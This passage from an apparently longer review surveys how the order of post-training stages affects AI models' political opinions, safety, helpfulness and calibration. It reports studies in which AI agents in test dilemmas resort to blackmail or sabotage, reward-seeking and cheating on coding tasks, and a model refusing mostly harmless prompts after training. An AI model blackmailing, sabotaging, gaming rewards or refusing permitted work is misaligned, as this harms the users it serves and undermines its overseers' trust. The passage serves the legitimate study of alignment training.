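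Merging weights is another possible remedy for forgetting, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that it did not work even with only two models.

A later test of joint training was less favourable, although it combined imitation with reinforcement learning rather than with DPO. Ding and colleagues found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 78.1 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. The estimated ceiling was 72.7 for LUFFY, which mixes the two, and 74.3 for reinforcement learning alone. SFT alone scored 76.9, so most of the advantage came from long training on example solutions. The sequential run could use 889,000 solutions and the mixed methods only about 37,000, but the mixed methods reportedly did worse when given the full set.

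The difference was far larger with Llama 3.2 3B, which initially solved 2.1% of the problems. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 3.0%, and two mixed methods reached 8.5% and 12.2%, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 68.7%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had strong mathematical training, the mixed methods learned faster than the alternatives. A model that rarely succeeds seems to need a separate imitation stage before it can learn much from rewards, whereas a capable one can learn from demonstrations and rewards at the same time.

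## Effects of stage order on values, safety and calibration

A finished model can be aligned in at least three senses. Its values are the positions it takes on questions where people disagree, such as whether to restrict immigration. Its safety is how rarely it helps with harmful requests or takes harmful actions. Its calibration is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right about 80 times out of 100 when it is 80% confident. Each is robust if it persists under new prompts and further training.

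Political neutrality and safety can move in different directions. When Chen and colleagues realigned the values of the larger Qwen model behind Thomson, its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its safety score in adversarial tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. The finished Thomson scored 97.3 for neutrality and 93.4 for safety. With the smaller Qwen model, neutrality also rose at each step, while safety stayed between 87.7 and 89.2.

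### Both orders of DPO and GRPO on survey opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested DPO and GRPO in both orders, which the Olmo 3 and Apertus teams did not do. It used multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys, keeping only those where the majorities of two groups gave different answers. This left 200 questions for groups that differed by party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. The training data came from half of the questions, each reworded in 25 ways, and the other half were held out.

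The researchers trained models on answers from two groups, in eleven mixtures ranging from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. SFT trained the model to imitate the selected group's answer, and DPO trained it to prefer that answer to the other group's. For each prompt, GRPO used one group's answer, drawn at random according to the mixture, and rewarded samples that matched it. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B each went through five training paths. Every stage before the last used a 50:50 mixture, so only the last stage could favour either group.

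The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match one group's majority, leaving out answers that match neither group's. Amplification is how much further this score is from 50% than the training mixture is. If 70% of the examples favour Democrats and the model sides with Democrats on 90% of questions, amplification is 20 points. Across the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor completely one-sided, average amplification can be at most 25 points, and it would be −25 points for a model that stayed at 50% throughout.

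The table averages the nine combinations of model and attribute.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Range across combinations | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 |

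Running GRPO last produced less amplification than running DPO last in eight of the nine combinations. The order SFT, DPO, GRPO produced the least amplification on average, but with Qwen, leaving out DPO reduced it further on all three attributes. On questions outside the training data, the models still moved towards the favoured group, but by less than would be expected from the mixture.

Some of this amplification comes from the scoring method. If 60% of the examples for a question favour one answer, a model that reproduces the data exactly gives that answer a probability of 0.6. The agreement score is based only on the most probable answer, so this model would be scored as agreeing completely. When Liu and colleagues used full probability distributions instead, amplification persisted on the covered questions but fell for every path, most of all for SFT. They warn that the ranking of the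 paths can depend on the choice of score.

For DPO and GRPO, amplification also follows from the objectives. Exact DPO with a small $\beta$ turns a modest majority among the preference pairs into a very large one in the model's answers. Under GRPO, the model earns the most reward by always giving the more common answer, and these runs had no KL penalty to prevent that.

Amplification mostly disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Their opinions then followed the training mixture roughly in proportion.

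### Why GRPO may change less after DPO

Liu and colleagues suggest that running DPO first makes the model's samples too similar for GRPO to learn from. As in mathematics, GRPO gets almost no training signal from a group of samples that all give the same answer. DPO does not have this problem when it follows GRPO, because it learns from stored pairs regardless of what the model would sample.

Their confidence measurements fit this explanation. They measured confidence on a scale from 0, meaning equal probability for every option, to 1, meaning certainty. After balanced training, confidence was below 0.25 for SFT alone, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. An even split between two answers would score 0 on a question with two options and 0.57 on one with five. The models that ended with GRPO after DPO were therefore neutral only on average, and nearly always committed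 to one side on individual questions.

The researchers suggest this as a possible mechanism but did not isolate it. GRPO still worked after DPO, since average amplification was 4.4, compared with −25 for a model that had not changed at all.

### Removing a preference learned earlier

A path that only weakly amplifies new opinions may also strongly preserve the model's existing ones. To test this, Liu and colleagues started from eleven SFT models whose party preferences ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They kept each model's original mixture for every stage before the last, then tried all eleven mixtures in the last stage. The table shows how many of the eleven models could not reach equal agreement with the two parties under any final mixture.

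| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, DPO | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed any preference. DPO on balanced pairs left the model close to where it started. Theory predicts this, because the reference model is a copy of the policy at the start of the stage, and DPO's optimum keeps the reference model's odds between two answers when each wins equally often. To cancel a preference of 1,000 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$, exact DPO needs the opposing answer to win about two-thirds of the pairs, since odds of 2 to 1 raised to the power $1/\beta$ give $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Liu and colleagues likewise found that stronger preferences needed larger opposing majorities.

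Two features of the design make the paths hard to compare. The three-stage models learned the original mixture twice before the attempt to reverse it, and the others learned it once, so extra training could explain why their preferences persisted more. SFT also had a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which may explain why it overwrote preferences so easily. The two three-stage paths are more comparable with each other, and ending with GRPO preserved more preferences in OLMo, while ending with DPO preserved more in Qwen.

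### Preferences under pressure

Two models can express the same opinions but differ in how easily those opinions change. Liu and colleagues measured this with the flip rate, the share of answers matching the model's preferred group that switched to the other group's answer after an intervention. Two interventions changed only the prompt, by attributing the opposing answer to other people or instructing the model to give it. Two others changed the weights, by shrinking the update from the last training stage or fine-tuning on the opposing group's answers. These are the results for Llama on party questions after two stages of training.

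| Preference after first → last stage | Opinion attributed to others | Direct instruction | Last update reduced | Further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → neutral | 21% | 58% | 7% | 27% |
| Neutral → Democratic | 9% | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Neutral → Republican | 2% | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Democratic → Democratic | 2% | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican → Republican | 0% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Republican → Democratic | 1% | 2% | 59% | 37% |
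| Democratic → Republican | 2% | 6% | 48% | 35% |

Models that learned a clear preference in the first stage generally resisted prompts better, even if the last stage had reversed that preference. But the reversal was fragile when the weights changed. Reducing the last update undid about half of it, and in the three-stage paths, further fine-tuning flipped 83% of the answers of models that had gone from Republican to Democratic. A developer who tests a corrected model only with new prompts could therefore overestimate how lasting the correction is.

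Smaller models also moved towards the opinions of teacher models when fine-tuned on the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks, including school mathematics. Opinions transferred most from teachers trained with SFT and GRPO, and least from those trained with SFT and DPO.

Amplification persisted with other random seeds, full-parameter training and instruction-tuned starting models. But choosing a numbered option is a narrow test of values. A group with a majority answer can still be almost evenly split, and a model that picks "somewhat harmful" from a list may give a balanced answer when asked the same question in conversation.

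### Values in free-form answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested written answers instead. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during training, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and left neutrality almost unchanged. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, although their creators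 had not set out to teach political opinions. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two standard preference datasets then changed these stances much less. The paper calls the changes minimal, which fits most of its results, but SimPO raised support on climate questions by 27 points and PPO by 20. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, so they provide little signal about which opinion to prefer.

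To provide a clearer signal, the researchers generated a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Preferring the supportive answers raised the model's support on immigration by 53 points with DPO and 15 points with SimPO, while PPO left it unchanged. When they preferred the opposed answers instead, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition.

The KL penalty probably kept values stable under PPO, since a smaller penalty allowed larger changes. That would also explain why GRPO, used without a KL penalty, changed opinions in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In both studies, SFT readily set a model's values, and later preference training could change them if its data contained a strong enough contrast.

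Something similar may hold for safety in Google's Gemini models. In a 2026 post, a Google DeepMind interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a coding task, the results were very close to those of the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The team limits its conclusion to Gemini. Reward-seeking did increase during o3's reinforcement learning, so later stages may matter more for some model families or behaviours.

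A trait can be hard to remove even when it is known to appear with SFT. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind reports that filtering examples of unwanted behaviour out of the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in either order

Safety training can conflict with training for helpfulness. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran two DPO stages in both orders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four datasets with two aims each. They scored each model on fixed pairs of answers for both aims, measuring DPO's margin against the original model throughout. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so the original model scores 50%.

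For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the results were as follows.

| Order | Aim | Margin after its own stage | Final margin | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless | Helpfulness | 0.731 | 0.228 | 55.4% |
| | Harmlessness | 0.609 | 0.609 | 59.7% |
| Harmless, then helpful | Harmlessness | 0.925 | 0.707 | 61.4% |
| | Helpfulness | 0.283 | 0.283 | 57.8% |

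Harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 69%, while helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by 24%. Training for harmlessness first also gave the better final result on both aims. But its accuracy leads were about two points, and each order was run once, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

The other datasets did not show the same pattern. PKU-SafeRLHF has much clearer safety labels, and there helpfulness training raised the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9. When harmlessness was trained second, the helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23 even though accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. Xu and colleagues had also found in their SafeRLHF experiments that it was hard to make one model both safe and helpful with DPO. With UltraFeedback, training for instruction following improved honesty and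 training for honesty improved instruction following, so both orders gave good results. With HelpSteer2, where the aims were detail and coherence, whichever was trained first lost between 7% and 22% of its margin.

Bhandari and colleagues also examined whether the second stage directly opposed the first. The gradients for the two aims were almost at right angles in every run, which suggests that the interference was indirect. This does not rule out conflict, because gradients over 84 million parameters can be nearly at right angles and still interfere after hundreds of updates. The study also scored stored answers instead of generating new ones, so it shows that preferences between those answers weakened, but any drop in real helpfulness could be larger or smaller.

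### Reasoning training after safety training

Many developers now run long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code after teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that verifiable rewards let a model gain reasoning ability without losing its safety training. Their argument uses the exact solution of the shared objective. Let $s$ be how safe an answer is and $g$ its chance of being correct, and let $w = e^{g/\beta}$ be the factor by which training reweights it. The change in average safety is then

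$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

computed over the reference model's answers. If correct answers are neither safer nor more dangerous than incorrect ones, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

This theory is useful, but it treats each prompt separately. Harmful requests are not among the training problems and earn no reward, so the theory predicts no change in how the model responds to them. Any actual change must come from parameters shared between the training problems and harmful requests, and the theory doesn't model this sharing. Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for prompts where correctness and safety are related. At the very small values of $\beta$ in their runs, the bound doesn't limit how much safety can change on problems that the model initially solves less than half the time.

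Their experiments compared Qwen models before and after training and used an automatic classifier to judge the models' answers to harmful requests. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 after SFT. The table breaks these averages down. Its last column covers about 1,400 requests from five test sets, and the two columns before it cover the 1,000 of these from BeaverTails, the largest set.

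| Starting model | Training | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | Change on all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| 7B Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
| 32B Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
| 7B, pretrained only | RLVR on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Math-7B | RLVR, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 |
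| Math-7B | RLVR, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 |
| 32B Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +15.2 |
| 32B Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +34.3 |

The average fall in harmfulness after RLVR comes entirely from the mathematics model, which gave harmful answers to most BeaverTails requests before any reinforcement learning. The three models that started from instruction-tuned versions all became slightly less safe. Their results are the relevant ones for judging whether later training weakens earlier safety training, and they suggest that it does so slightly.

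SFT did far more damage to the same 32-billion-parameter model, but the two SFT models are public releases trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The SFT examples may have taught the model to answer in a style that rarely includes refusals, or they may have moved it further from its starting point.

### Whether on-policy data reduce forgetting

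RLVR plausibly has an advantage because it trains on the model's own answers. The model is already likely to produce these, so raising the probability of the correct ones may require only small changes to the rest of its behaviour. SFT on another model's answers has to raise the probability of text the model was unlikely to produce. This explanation fits the skill losses that Thomson's developers saw from SFT and Olmo 3's nearly unchanged safety score during RLVR.

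Training on on-policy data can still change safety behaviour. The smaller Apertus model became far more likely to refuse mostly harmless prompts after online DPO on its own answers. What the judge rewards can matter as much as which model wrote the answers. A cleaner test of the answers' source would be to fine-tune one safe model on its own correct solutions and a copy on another model's solutions to the same problems, stop both at equal accuracy, and compare their safety.

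The model's own answers can also be poor material for teaching new behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or other harmful acts. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of the model facing similar dilemmas, keeping only those in which it behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

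Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test improved test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advises users on their own ethical problems, improved test results by as much and did better in the audits. The change produced by the less similar data therefore held up better under new prompts.

### Persistence through and after reinforcement learning

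Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether early alignment training survives later reinforcement learning. Before the chat stage, they trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, during which alignment continued to improve, including in the baseline model trained without the documents. This is direct evidence that a later stage need not erase the effects of an earlier one, at least when the reinforcement learning includes its own safety training, as Anthropic's does. The experiment did not test training on the documents after reinforcement learning, so it does not show that teaching values early is better.

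In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI instead put alignment training inside the reinforcement learning stage. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, the 5% covered only health, and the model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of cheating and deception.

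The researchers then fine-tuned both models on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The scores of the model with the extra alignment data fell less and stayed higher, and it also resisted harmful prompts better. The researchers say further work is needed to identify why the effect persists.

Together with the Gemini results, these experiments suggest that alignment can be taught in more than one stage. None of them compares training the same model on the same safety data before and after reasoning training, so they do not establish which position is best. Mixing a little alignment data into the reasoning stage avoids some of the problem, because the model never spends a long period being rewarded only for correct solutions.

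### Calibration after each stage

The training objectives suggest that calibration should depend heavily on the last stage. If experts gave answer A to 70% of similar questions and B to the rest, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Under RLVR, if A is correct 70% of the time and B otherwise, always choosing A earns an average reward of 0.7, while choosing it 70% of the time earns only 0.58. Without a KL penalty, the best policy therefore gives A a probability of 1, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. DPO with a small $\beta$ also pushes the model towards overconfidence.

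By this reasoning, ending with DPO or RLVR should make a model's token probabilities overconfident, and a final SFT stage could partly correct them if its examples reflect real uncertainty. Training can also separately reward a model for stating its confidence in words. The OpenAI experiment rewarded expressing uncertainty, and the model scored higher on transparency about its own reasoning and limits, but those scores do not measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

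The confidence measurements by Liu and colleagues fit the prediction that DPO makes a model more certain, but they cannot test calibration because survey opinions have no correct answer. Neither their experiments nor those of Bhandari and colleagues provide a controlled test of how stage order affects calibration. Such a test would involve training the same model on the same data in both orders, then comparing its confidence with its accuracy on factual questions after every stage. It would need to measure token probabilities and stated confidence separately, because a model that always gives the same answer can still say it is only 70% sure.
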